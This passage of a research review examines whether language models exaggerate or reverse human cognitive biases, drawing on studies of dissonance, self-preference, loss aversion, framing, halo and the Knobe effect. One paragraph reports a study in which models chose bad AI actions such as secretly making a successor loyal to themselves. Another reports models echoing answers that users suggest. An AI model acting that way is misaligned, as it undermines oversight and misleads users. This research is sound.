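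Scale points are therefore a better basis for comparison. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025), GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing to write a favourable essay than after choosing to write a critical one, and his impact on Russia two points higher. Lehr told the Gazette that 600 words don't usually move people's opinion of a public figure that far. This makes an exaggerated effect plausible, but the studies didn't have people write the same essays and answer the same questions.

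The effect of choice on people's attitudes is itself in doubt. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated the essay experiment with people in many laboratories. People with a high degree of choice changed their attitudes no more than people with little choice, though writing against one's own view changed attitudes more than writing a neutral essay did (*Investigators at University of Toulouse Detail Findings in Psychological Science*, Psychology & Psychiatry Journal, 2024). *When Replication Fails*, by Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, discusses possible reasons for the failure, including problems with how the experiment gave people a sense of choice. GPT-4o's results fit the textbook account of people better than the results of this replication, the largest so far.

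### Does the model need to have written the essay?

In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) argue that GPT-4o's ratings just follow the tone of whatever text comes before them. They repeated the first Putin study three times. The ratings moved towards the essay whether GPT-4o wrote it or the user supplied it. A person who only reads someone else's essay hasn't acted against their own beliefs, so dissonance can't explain the shift after a supplied essay.

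This explains most of the shift convincingly, and it fits the large effect of essays written under orders. But Cummins and colleagues didn't vary choice, so their experiments don't explain why apparent choice made the shift larger. On this, they say only that small changes to a prompt can have large and unintuitive effects. A shift in both cases also doesn't mean the two shifts were equally large. If GPT-4o resembles the models that were more confident in their own answers, its own essays might affect it more than a user's.

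In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) say that they have new data against the criticism of their original study and that they never claimed GPT-4o was sentient, only that it mimics human dissonance. Even that claim is hard to reconcile with the results for the critical essays. Dissonance requires a conflict, and some of GPT-4o's answers described Putin as a somewhat bad leader. If that was already its usual view, writing a critical essay created no conflict, yet its ratings of him still fell.

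### Favouring one's own name

People usually rate themselves, and things connected with them, more highly than others. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) tested eight models for the same preference, with 72 experiments and about 41,000 queries. In the main task, a model was given a list of good and bad words, such as "love" and "war", and had to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each word. A score of 100% means the model gave every good word to itself and every bad word to its rival, and 50% means no preference.

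GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 87% and 98% on their public websites. But when Lehr and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same task through the developer interface, it scored 51% and 53%. This is probably because the website adds a hidden instruction identifying the model as ChatGPT, and the developer interface doesn't. Without that instruction, GPT-4o didn't reliably identify itself, and when asked which version of Claude it was, it answered Claude 2.0.

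This made it possible to change a model's apparent identity with one sentence. The table gives the scores in favour of the model's real name:

| Model | Rival | Told its real name | Told it was the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Gemini | 94.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | Claude | 91.2% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT | 98.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude | 89.5% | 11.8% |

The preference followed the assigned name in every case, although Gemini 2.0 Flash ended up roughly neutral when told that it was ChatGPT. The preference also transferred to Kingo, a model that Lehr and colleagues had invented. When told their real names, models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families also preferred those names, and false names weakened or fully reversed this preference.

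Just mentioning a name wasn't enough, because telling a model "You are not ChatGPT" didn't produce the same preference for GPT. Role-play is harder to rule out. Lehr and colleagues conclude that the models weren't merely playing a part, because telling them to be neutral and unbiased barely changed the results. But a model could fail to follow that instruction and still be playing ChatGPT. Stronger evidence against role-play is that both models tested favoured words such as "me" and "myself" even without an assigned name.

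Scores near 100% don't necessarily mean that the preference is strong. The task forces a choice for every word, so a slight preference can decide all of them, and a model that gives its own name to the first good word may continue the pattern down the list. The effect sizes don't reliably measure strength either, since one reached d = 37.5 because GPT-4o gave almost identical answers every time. The results show a preference in the human direction, but without people doing the same task, they can't show that it is exaggerated.

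The preference was much smaller in more realistic decisions. Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate job applicants who praised one model and dismissed the other, as well as security software and medical chatbots that ran on one of the two models. The models favoured the option that matched their assigned identity in 20 of 24 comparisons, often by less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. When GPT-4o was told its real name, it gave 5.17 to an applicant who praised GPT and 4.98 to one who praised Gemini. When it was told that it was Gemini, it gave 5.05 to the first applicant and 5.12 to the second.

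A model's other opinions sometimes outweighed the name it was assigned. When Gemini 2.0 Flash was told its real name, it still rated a medical chatbot that ran on Claude as slightly safer than one that ran on Gemini, by 4.10 to 3.96. When told that it was Claude, it rated the Claude chatbot about the same, at 4.09, but lowered the Gemini chatbot's rating to 3.72.

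## Do these biases come from imitating human text?

People wrote most of the text that base models learn from, so that text is an obvious possible source of the models' biases. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) lists training text as one of three causes, alongside network design and fine-tuning. If models simply imitated people, their biases would have the same direction as human biases and be about the same size. Several results described earlier don't fit this. Most of the nine models tested on coin tosses showed hardly any loss aversion, and four small models asked less for a mug than they would pay for one.

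### How prediction could exaggerate a bias

Predicting text about people is different from behaving like the average person. In the disease problem, 72% of the students who read about lives saved chose the safe programme. A textbook is likely to shorten this to "people prefer the safe option when they read about lives saved". A model that follows that summary will choose the safe programme every time, because the summary leaves out the 28% who did not.

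The temperature setting can have a similar effect. At a temperature of 1, a model samples its answers according to the probabilities it has learned. At a lower temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1, which makes likely answers likelier. Suppose a model had learned the students' shares exactly and answered in one word:

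| Temperature | Gambles, "saved" | Gambles, "die" | Signed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 78% | +50 |
| 0.7 | 21% | 86% | +65 |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | +100 |

This model would be a perfect imitator, but at the lower settings a researcher would report an exaggerated framing effect.

The halo effect shows another way prediction could exaggerate a bias. It is the human tendency to let a good or bad impression of one attribute affect judgments of unrelated ones. Malberg and colleagues test for it by asking a model to rate one attribute of something, then asking again after describing a separate attribute favourably or unfavourably. Psychologists usually explain the human effect by proposing that people form an overall impression and apply it to everything else. A language model may show the effect without forming such an impression, because most texts keep a consistent tone. A reference letter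 that begins by praising someone's punctuality will probably go on to praise their work. A model therefore predicts text more accurately if it expects one favourable sentence to follow another, whether or not the attributes are related.

Someone writing an advertisement or a complaint picks the facts that suit it, so praise may follow praise more regularly in text than in people's private judgments. This could make the effect larger in models than in people.

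Recent measurements fit the tone account but don't show exaggeration. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, grade student essays on several traits. He measured halo as the correlation between trait scores after controlling for essay quality and grader severity. When six of the cheaper models scored each trait in a separate request, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Each request still contained the whole essay, so a general impression could still have affected every score, but the requests no longer included the model's earlier scores. This suggests that about half of the halo came from keeping each new score consistent with the previous ones.

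On two sets of essays, the models' median halo was smaller than that of either trained human grader. On the first set, the models' median was 0.19, and the human graders had 0.36 and 0.47. On the second, the models' median was 0.37, and the human graders had 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli added this comparison after seeing the main results, which had pointed the other way, and considers it unresolved whether models or people show the larger halo.

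### Exchanging the fine-tuning data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) swapped the instruction data of two base models to find out at which stage of training biases arise. OLMo-7B is normally fine-tuned on Tulu-2, a dataset of conversations, and T5-11B on Flan, a collection of more than a thousand language tasks. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each model on each dataset three times, using different random seeds, which change the order of the examples and some of the starting values. They then scored the 12 resulting models on 32 biases, 30 of them from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues.

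The 32 scores of a model make up its bias profile. If profiles come from the instruction data, models that shared a dataset should have similar ones, and if they come from earlier training, models that shared a base model should. Itzhak and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score, which compares a model's average distance to its own group (a) with its average distance to the other group (b):

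- silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

A score of 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means overlapping groups. Grouping the models by base model gave 0.104, by instruction data 0.028, and at random 0.014. An algorithm that searched for the best two groups, given no information about the models, also reached 0.104. So the base model matters more than the instruction data, but 0.104 is a low score. Models with the same base were on average only 11% closer to each other than to the rest, compared with 4% for models with the same instruction data.

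Itzhak and colleagues found the same order in six models that other developers had built from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, with 0.096 for the base model and 0.014 for the instruction data. This is weaker support than it looks, because six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the best possible division would come up by chance one time in ten.

### What the profiles leave open

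Similar profiles don't tell us which way any one bias points. These are the scores from the three runs of each combination, where positive means the human direction and Itzhak and colleagues treat anything between −0.088 and +0.088 as zero:

| Base model and data | Framing | Endowment | Status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | +0.66, +0.32, +0.60 | −0.49, −0.49, −0.66 | −0.53, −0.44, +0.27 |
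| OLMo, Flan | +0.58, +0.46, +0.36 | −0.16, −0.27, 0.00 | +0.02, +0.03, −0.02 |
| T5, Flan | −0.06, +0.09, +0.29 | +0.34, −0.37, −0.51 | −0.01, +0.05, +0.52 |
| T5, Tulu-2 | +0.14, +0.22, +0.04 | −0.04, −0.16, 0.00 | +0.04, −0.04, −0.06 |

OLMo had a human-like framing effect in all six runs. But its status-quo score with Tulu-2 was strongly negative for two seeds and positive for the third, even though all three runs used the same base model and data. A researcher with only one of these models could have reported either a reversed bias or a human-like one, depending on the seed.

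Itzhak and colleagues argue that averaging over seeds recovers the stable pattern, since the averages correlate with the scores of the developers' own fine-tuned versions (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5). They count agreement in about two thirds of the biases, but in many of these both scores are close to zero. On the 30 benchmark biases, the developers' versions had 24 scores outside the zero band, and most of the new runs fell on the same side for only nine of those 24. Chance may not be the only reason for the mismatches, because Itzhak and colleagues used a fine-tuning method that needs less compute and only a small part of Flan.

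The direction of the bias did follow the base model in one case, belief bias, which is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows from the premises. For logically valid arguments, all six OLMo models had negative scores and all six T5 models had positive ones, whichever dataset they were trained on.

This is good evidence that something before fine-tuning matters, but it doesn't fit the imitation hypothesis well. Both base models learned from large amounts of human text, so a general human tendency in that text can't explain why they came out on opposite sides. The two also differ in size and architecture, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the text. The survey cites Itzhak and colleagues as evidence that models inherit human errors from language, but they didn't trace any bias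 to the text. The base models also showed little bias before fine-tuning, with scores between −0.03 and +0.09 on the three measures for which Itzhak and colleagues published base scores. The researchers assume that the biases were already there in a hidden form.

Pretraining text isn't always written by humans. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) points out that the developers of Qwen2.5 used earlier chat models to write some of its pretraining data and to filter the rest. A bias in a Qwen base model could therefore come from another model's fine-tuning.

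### A preference that the evidence doesn't contain

A more direct way to study imitation is to describe human behaviour to a model and see whether it follows. Yechiam and Tarabeih did this with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, using two invented currencies called Tenits and Tanas that exchange one for one. In their first study, the prompt reported that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, along with three similar choices. People who turn down the larger sum must value Tenits more. In the second study, the prompt reported that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, which anyone who likes money would do. (Half of the sessions had the names the other way round.)

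To see how little the second kind of choice reveals, let v be the value of one Tana, measured in Tenits. Preferring 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas means that 11v is less than 12, and the other choices work in the same way:

| Reported choice | What it implies |
|---|---|
| 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas | v is below 1.091 |
| 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas | v is below 1.077 |
| 111 Tenits over 109 Tanas | v is below 1.018 |
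| 413 Tenits over 407 Tanas | v is below 1.015 |

Someone who values the currencies equally (v = 1) would make all four choices, as would someone who slightly prefers Tanas (v = 1.01).

The models then chose between a lottery and a sure amount. The lottery paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability, so its average value is 5 + 5v Tenits, where v is the value of one Tana in Tenits. A sure 10 Tenits is better than the lottery if v is below 1, and a sure 8 Tenits is better only if v is below 0.6. A sure 5 Tenits is worse on average however much one prefers Tenits, because the lottery pays an average of 5 Tenits plus 5 Tanas.

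In both studies, the models chose the sure amount more often when it was in the currency that people had chosen. In the first, this preference appeared in 37.5% of sessions when the sure amount was 10, equal in exchange value to the expected winnings, and in 17.0% even when it was 5, half of the expected winnings. The effect in the second study was d = 0.72, but Yechiam and Tarabeih report the effect in the first as both 0.61 and 0.82, so it isn't clear which study had the larger one. In every session of the second study, GPT-4o inferred in its written answer that people preferred the currency they had chosen.

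That inference doesn't follow from the numbers, but the prompt encouraged it. In both studies, the prompt also stated that people "tend to treat them differently" and introduced the choices as examples of this. Human readers might well draw the same inference from that wording, and Yechiam and Tarabeih didn't test any people. Giving up half of one's expected winnings to follow the crowd is harder to defend.

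### Copying reported loss aversion

In the third study, Yechiam and Tarabeih described an invented experiment with coin tosses that win $6 or lose between $2 and $7. One version reported that most people refused the tosses with losses of $4 or more, which is loss aversion. The other reported that most people accepted every toss except the one that loses $7. The experiment had either 43 participants or 10,583. The models then decided on the same tosses themselves, with these average values of λ, the weight on losses relative to gains:

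| Model | People loss-averse, 43 | People loss-averse, 10,583 | People gain-seeking, 43 | People gain-seeking, 10,583 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.218 | 1.257 | 1.072 | 1.072 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.742 | 1.742 | 0.929 | 0.940 |

Both models became more loss-averse after reading a report that people are loss-averse, and the report's sample size made no significant difference. Sample size should have mattered to anyone using the report as evidence about people in general. In the report, 55% of participants refused the $4 toss. The standard error of that share is about 7.6 percentage points with 43 participants, so the true share could easily be below half, but only about half a point with 10,583.

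Qwen's figures also show how a description of the typical person can produce an exaggerated bias. A model that accepts losses up to $3 and refuses those from $4 gets a λ of (6/4 + 6/3)/2 = 1.75 by Yechiam and Tarabeih's method. Qwen's average of 1.742 suggests that it switched at this point in almost every session. Half of the people in the report accepted the $3 toss and only 55% refused the $4 one, so Qwen appears to have consistently made a choice that a narrow majority of people made.

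The figures below 1 probably don't show a reversal, because they also depend on whether the model accepts the break-even toss. A model that weighs gains and losses equally scores 1.10 if it refuses that toss, but (6/7 + 6/6)/2 = 0.93 if it accepts.

In the last study, the models were given real research on loss aversion, including papers that describe it as a bias. With the abstract by Brown and colleagues, who found a λ of 1.96 in humans, GPT-4o's λ was 1.785 and Qwen's was 1.170. With the abstract by Yechiam and Zeif, who found a human λ of 1.07, GPT-4o's was 1.043 and Qwen's was 1.047. GPT-4o was also given the full papers, and its λ was 1.519 with the first and 1.082 with the second. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that papers about biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies.

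The instructions weaken this conclusion. Yechiam and Tarabeih told the models to answer using only the information in the abstract. A model that followed this instruction had little information except how people behaved, so it may have interpreted the question as being about people's behaviour. The third study is better evidence of copying because it had no such instruction. Even so, copying depends on how the researcher asks. When GPT-4o decided on all the tosses at once instead of one by one, the reported behaviour affected its answers only where gain and loss were equal, so following people did not lower the expected payoff.

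### From prompts to training

Putting a paper in a prompt gives only indirect evidence about the effects of training. The prompt contains one account of human behaviour immediately before the question, whereas the training data contains many accounts spread over an enormous amount of other text, some of which explain why the behaviour is a mistake. GPT-4o's results suggest that the two can have different effects. Its training data almost certainly included descriptions of loss aversion, which are common in books and on the web, yet its λ was only 1.09 without a paper in the prompt.

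The direct test is to change the training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, varying what the training text said about AI systems. They asked each version to choose, as an AI assistant, between an acceptable action and a bad one, such as secretly making its successor loyal to itself. The version trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI lowered this to 31%. Adding stories and articles in which AI systems behave well, about 1% of the training text, lowered it to 9%, and the model kept most of this advantage after fine-tuning. Adding the same amount of text about AI systems that behave badly raised it to 51%, but had no effect on questions about situations that the added documents didn't cover.

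Descriptions of behaviour in training text can change what a model does, though not always in the direction described. After fine-tuning, the version trained on extra bad examples behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. These results concern descriptions of AI behaviour, which may affect a model more than descriptions of human shoppers or gamblers do.

Models already exist that would allow a similar test for human biases. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) used a model trained on text up to 1930 and mentions a twin with the same architecture and training budget, trained on modern web text. The older model's training text can't include the disease problem or prospect theory. If both models showed the same framing effect, training on the research literature couldn't be necessary to produce it, though training on ordinary human writing still could be.

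Some human-like patterns may emerge even without training on ordinary writing. In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained a very small model only on a million equations, such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. They chose the numbers to match how often different probabilities and sums of money occur in everyday life. When they reduced the model's internal representation of each amount to a single number, the results followed a curve like prospect theory's, with a λ of 1.4. The curves were less human-like when all numbers were equally common in training.

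Zhu and colleagues predicted human choices from the small model's internal representations, using a formula they had fitted to human data. The model itself never made a choice, so their result doesn't show that it was loss-averse. But the result does mean that a model's resemblance to people isn't proof that it copied them, because both could have adapted to the same frequencies of numbers.

### Why imitation doesn't produce a reversal by itself

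Imitation can plausibly explain biases in the human direction, such as OLMo's framing effect, and some exaggerated ones. It predicts people's behaviour best when that behaviour depends on their earlier dealings with each other. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their fine-tuned versions on more than 10,000 human decisions. In bargaining and other games with several rounds, the base models predicted people better in nearly ten times as many comparisons as the fine-tuned ones. For single choices between lotteries, which are closer to the usual tests of loss aversion, the fine-tuned versions predicted people better.

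None of the mechanisms that exaggerate a human bias would reverse it. Lowering the temperature pushes the shares of answers towards 0% or 100%, but it never changes which of two shares is larger, so a positive effect can't become negative. Descriptions of the typical human error and a consistent tone also push answers in the human direction. Imperfect imitation would at most weaken or remove the bias.

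Imitation could reverse a bias only if the text differed from people's usual judgments in the right way, which is possible because writing isn't a random sample of behaviour. A sale normally happens only when the buyer values the thing at least as much as the seller does, so a model that learned prices from accounts of completed sales might expect buyers to value things more than sellers do. That would match the four small models' low selling prices and high buying prices, but nobody has tested this explanation. A model might also learn from advice about biases and overcorrect, for instance by lowering its selling price because it has read that owners ask too much. In both cases, the reversal would depend on which texts the model follows, so knowing only that it learned from people wouldn't be enough to predict it.

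## Does fine-tuning exaggerate or reverse biases?

Fine-tuning can give a model a bias that its base version barely shows, and that bias is sometimes larger than the human one. The best evidence comes from testing the same model before and after fine-tuning. There is less evidence that fine-tuning reverses human biases, although at least one model acquired a reversed bias this way. Fine-tuning explains a reversal more easily than imitation of people does, because it rewards some answers over others and can push a model away from what people usually do.

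Raters may reward caution, which could exaggerate a model's omission bias. Suppose a user asks whether to report a colleague. If the model recommends reporting, a rater can easily picture the harm that might follow and blame the advice. A recommendation to wait looks safer, particularly to a rater who has the same bias. *Instructed* answers may also become more agreeable or virtuous than accurate, because raters like a model that sympathises with victims and condemns prejudice. Training may also make answers less varied, so that a model responds the same way almost every time to a question that divides people.

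### How a small preference becomes a near-certain answer

The best-known form of preference fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a reward model, a program that scores answers by how much raters would like them, and then train the language model to earn high scores. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that the raters' biases become part of the reward model, so the language model can reproduce or amplify them.

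The arithmetic of the method shows how amplification can happen. Suppose raters compare a cautious answer with a bold one and prefer the cautious one 60% of the time. A standard reward model turns this into a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training then raises the language model's average score, minus a penalty for moving away from its earlier answers. The strength of the penalty is β (beta). If training reaches its optimum:

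- new odds of the cautious answer = old odds × e^(score difference / β)

| Cautious answers before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 30% | 39% | 49% | 96% |

With β = 1, a model that starts out undecided ends up with the raters' 60/40 split. With β = 0.1, the same ratings make it cautious 98% of the time. In the second row, the model starts out preferring the bold answer, and a weak penalty reverses that preference, which lowering the temperature could never do.

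A reward model can also add preferences that the raters don't have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and AI evaluators on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. The models and evaluators preferred the more structured answer in 89.5% of cases and the wordier one in 60.1%. When the feature was vagueness or jargon, their preferences were miscalibrated more than half the time. This only indirectly supports the idea that ratings teach models to favour inaction, because a vague answer doesn't necessarily recommend doing nothing.

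### One model with and without chat training

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat model and Centaur, a version trained on human choices in psychology experiments. According to Dolan, the chat model strongly favoured inaction and the answer "no", while the base model and Centaur did not. Maier told Dolan that the biases were caused by efforts to match what the company and its users considered good chatbot behaviour.

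Centaur matters to the argument because the base model's result is hard to interpret by itself. A base model that doesn't treat the prompt as a question to answer may respond more or less at random, and random answers favour neither inaction nor "no". Centaur had extensive training in answering. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports that its training data contain 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur's result also shows that further training doesn't automatically produce these biases, so the content of the training must matter.

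Centaur learned from people, who have some omission bias, so it probably had some too. Its bias seems to have been much weaker than the chat model's.

The comparison of Llama 3.1's base and chat versions shows that chat training can produce both biases, but results from one model family can't show how often this happens. They also don't show which stage of training is responsible, because the chat version went through both instruction tuning and preference fine-tuning, and the study compared only the final version with the base model. The other three models in the 2025 experiments were GPT and Claude models, whose base versions aren't public. Chat training doesn't always favour "no", since Claude Sonnet 5 leaned slightly towards "yes" in Huang's tests.

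A much broader comparison suggests that fine-tuning generally makes models less like people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments. They then measured how much probability models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families gave to the answers that people had actually chosen. The base model did better than its fine-tuned version in almost every comparison. The average differences were small, with d = 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but they grew over successive generations of Qwen:

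| Generation | Loss of fit after instruction tuning (d) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

This makes it less likely that Llama 3.1 is a peculiar case, although the two papers aren't fully independent, since Cheung and Maier co-authored both. It doesn't show the direction of any bias, because a model predicts people less accurately whether it exaggerates their bias, reverses it or lacks it. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct reasoning overwrites human errors. The single lottery choices that Shapira and colleagues studied are also an exception to the general trend.

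### Harmful and helpful side effects

The Knobe effect is people's tendency to judge a harmful side effect as more intentional than a helpful one, even when, in both cases, the person who caused it knew it would happen and didn't care. Calling this a bias assumes that intention depends only on what was in the person's mind, which some philosophers dispute.

Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for the effect in base and fine-tuned versions of six open models. In one of their 80 scenarios, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring about the effect on them. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether he caused the deaths intentionally. Half of the scenarios had harmful side effects and half had helpful ones, and each model rated each scenario 283 times. The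 gap is the average rating for harm minus the average for help:

| Model | Gap, base version | Gap, fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.05 | 1.70 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.09 | 3.08 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

In an earlier study, 22 people rated 20 of the same scenarios, and their ratings showed a gap of 3.15. Fine-tuning produced the human bias in all six models, but the gap exceeded the human one only in the two larger Gemmas. The human figure is rough because it comes from few people and a quarter of the scenarios.

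The small gaps in the base models have two possible explanations. The models may have had no tendency to treat harm and help differently, or their ratings may have depended little on the scenario. The base version of Mistral gave average ratings of 3.61 for harm and 3.55 for help, as one would expect from a model that ignored the side effect. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 63% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 68% for the fine-tuned version, but MMLU is multiple-choice and doesn't test whether a model can give ratings on a scale. Scenarios with obvious answers, such as one in which Bill says he wants to harm somebody and another in which he trips, would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

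Raimondi and colleagues also tried to find where in the network the effect arises. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each passing numbers called activations to the next. They ran each scenario through both versions of a model and, for each layer in turn, fed the base version's activations into the remaining layers of the fine-tuned version. At the layer where this worked best, the gap fell to 0.00 in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral, and to 0.03 in Gemma 2 9B. They concluded that the bias is in a few middle-to-late layers.

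The experiment doesn't locate the bias precisely, because the activations at a layer carry the results of all the layers before it. Replacing them with the base version's activations undoes everything that fine-tuning changed up to that point. The base version has almost no Knobe effect, so it isn't surprising that its activations remove most of the effect. In Llama, the swap worked at layer 11 of 32. The 21 fine-tuned layers after it didn't recreate the effect, which suggests that changes in the first third of the network are necessary for it.

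The average loss of about 1% on four standard tests understates the harm done by the swap. Mistral lost 9.8 percentage points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and gained 5.9 points on MMLU, so the two changes almost cancel out in the average. Both moved Mistral's scores towards those of its base version, so the swap seems to have undone much of the fine-tuning along with the bias.

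### What narrower answers do to a bias

Where people disagree, a fine-tuned model may give the majority's answer every time. A human split of 60/40 then becomes 100/0. Whether this exaggerates a bias depends on where the human shares lie. In this invented example, the effect is the first share minus the second:

| People, two wordings | Human effect | Model that always gives the majority answer | Model's effect |
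|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | +20 | 100% and 0% | +100 |
| 80% and 60% | +20 | 100% and 100% | 0 |

The same 20-point human bias grows to 100 points in the first row and falls to zero in the second. Narrowing exaggerates a bias only if the majority answer changes between the two wordings, and it never reverses a bias.

A narrower spread also inflates standardised effects such as d. The ratings of Raimondi and colleagues are a real example. The spread below combines the published figures for harmful and helpful side effects, on the assumption that the human ones are also standard deviations:

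| | Gap in points | Spread | Gap divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.15 | 0.85 | 3.7 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 1.67 | 0.32 | 5.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B, fine-tuned | 6.07 | 1.25 | 4.8 |

Mistral's gap is about half the human gap, but its standardised effect is larger than the human one. It is also larger than that of Gemma 2 27B, whose gap is more than three times as wide as Mistral's.

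Narrowing alone doesn't explain several results. Narrowing Mistral's base ratings around their averages would have left a gap of 0.06, but the actual gap was 1.67. In the collective action problems, people were split about evenly, so there was no overall majority for the models to exaggerate. More generally, Binz and colleagues argue that a model that only became more certain would keep the same most likely answer. It should therefore match people's choices just as often, but the fine-tuned models matched them less often.

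Forced choices between two options can create the same problem as narrowing. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* checked for this by also having GPT-4o answer on nine-point scales. GPT-4o inferred people's competence from their faces more strongly than human participants did, and the larger effect remained on those scales. But the model was prompted to rely on its instincts when uncertain, which may have encouraged such inferences.

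### Agreeable and virtuous answers

Evidence from base models directly supports the idea that training rewards agreeableness. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* tested whether an irrelevant cue in the prompt, such as an answer suggested by the user, changed a model's answer. In four of five model families, the base model changed its answer only 0.2% to 4% as often as the fine-tuned version. The exception was Qwen, whose developers had used chat models to write some of its pretraining text.

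The study also looked for a pattern of activations that corresponds to following the cue. This pattern was faint in the base models and three to five times stronger after fine-tuning. In the base models, it was clearest for suggested answers, which resemble instructions, and very weak for most of the other cues. At least some of this bias therefore seems to develop from something already in the base model.

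Language models tend to give socially desirable answers on personality tests. In *Large language models display human-like social desirability biases in Big Five personality surveys*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) varied how many questions a model was given at once. When there were enough questions for the model to recognise a personality test, its answers moved towards desirable traits, such as more extraversion and less neuroticism. GPT-4's scores shifted by 1.20 standard deviations and Llama 3's by 0.98, which are large effects by human standards. The standard deviations come from human responses, so a narrow spread in the models' answers can't have inflated these figures.

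Models also seem to idealise victims more than people do. The virtuous victim effect is the tendency to see someone as more moral because somebody has wronged them. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, described a student called Lucia who lends her iPad to a classmate. The classmate either returns it or breaks it, and the model rates Lucia's character on a nine-point scale:

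| Model | iPad returned | iPad broken | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1 | 8.0 | +1.9 |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | 6.5 | 7.9 | +1.4 |
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | 7.9 | 8.8 | +0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.7 | 7.4 | +0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8.2 | 8.7 | +0.5 |

Four of the five models showed a larger effect than the +0.5 found in humans in the experiment that Liu adapted. The evidence is limited to ten answers per version of one story, and Liu did not test that story on people.

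In people, the effect shrinks if the victim of a sexual assault had earlier consented to intimacy. Liu found no such reduction in the two models that answered both versions, but each model gave the victim 9.0 out of 9 every time. Ratings at the top of the scale could easily hide a difference.

Liu's other results are evidence against a general tendency to exaggerate human biases. Knowing that an expert witness came from a prestigious university changed the models' judgments by 0.1 to 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.5 points in people. Four of the five models also showed a weaker tendency than people to award higher damages against a prestigious company. Training that rewards sympathy would explain why the effect for victims is larger than in people while the effects of prestige are mostly smaller, but Liu tested no base models.

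### Condemning a judgment that the model also makes

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a task on which people contradict themselves. The models first read about a man and a woman, one a pilot and the other a flight attendant, and estimated which was the pilot. Both models thought the man was more likely to be the pilot. They then updated their estimates on learning that one of the two people had spoken to air traffic control. After some unrelated questions, the models read about a man and a woman who had each performed surgery. "Person X" said the man was more likely to be a doctor, and the models rated this statement from 1 to 7.

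People gave median ratings of 3 to 4 for how fair, just, accurate and intelligent the statement was. GPT-4o's median was 2 on all four, and Claude's was 1. Claude gave the lowest possible rating for fairness and justice in all 840 sessions. In a separate experiment with imaginary money, Claude gave Person X nothing for this statement but 15 cents for saying the two were equally likely to be doctors. GPT-4o gave 14 cents for the first statement and 15 for the second, so it paid almost the same for both despite its low ratings of the first.

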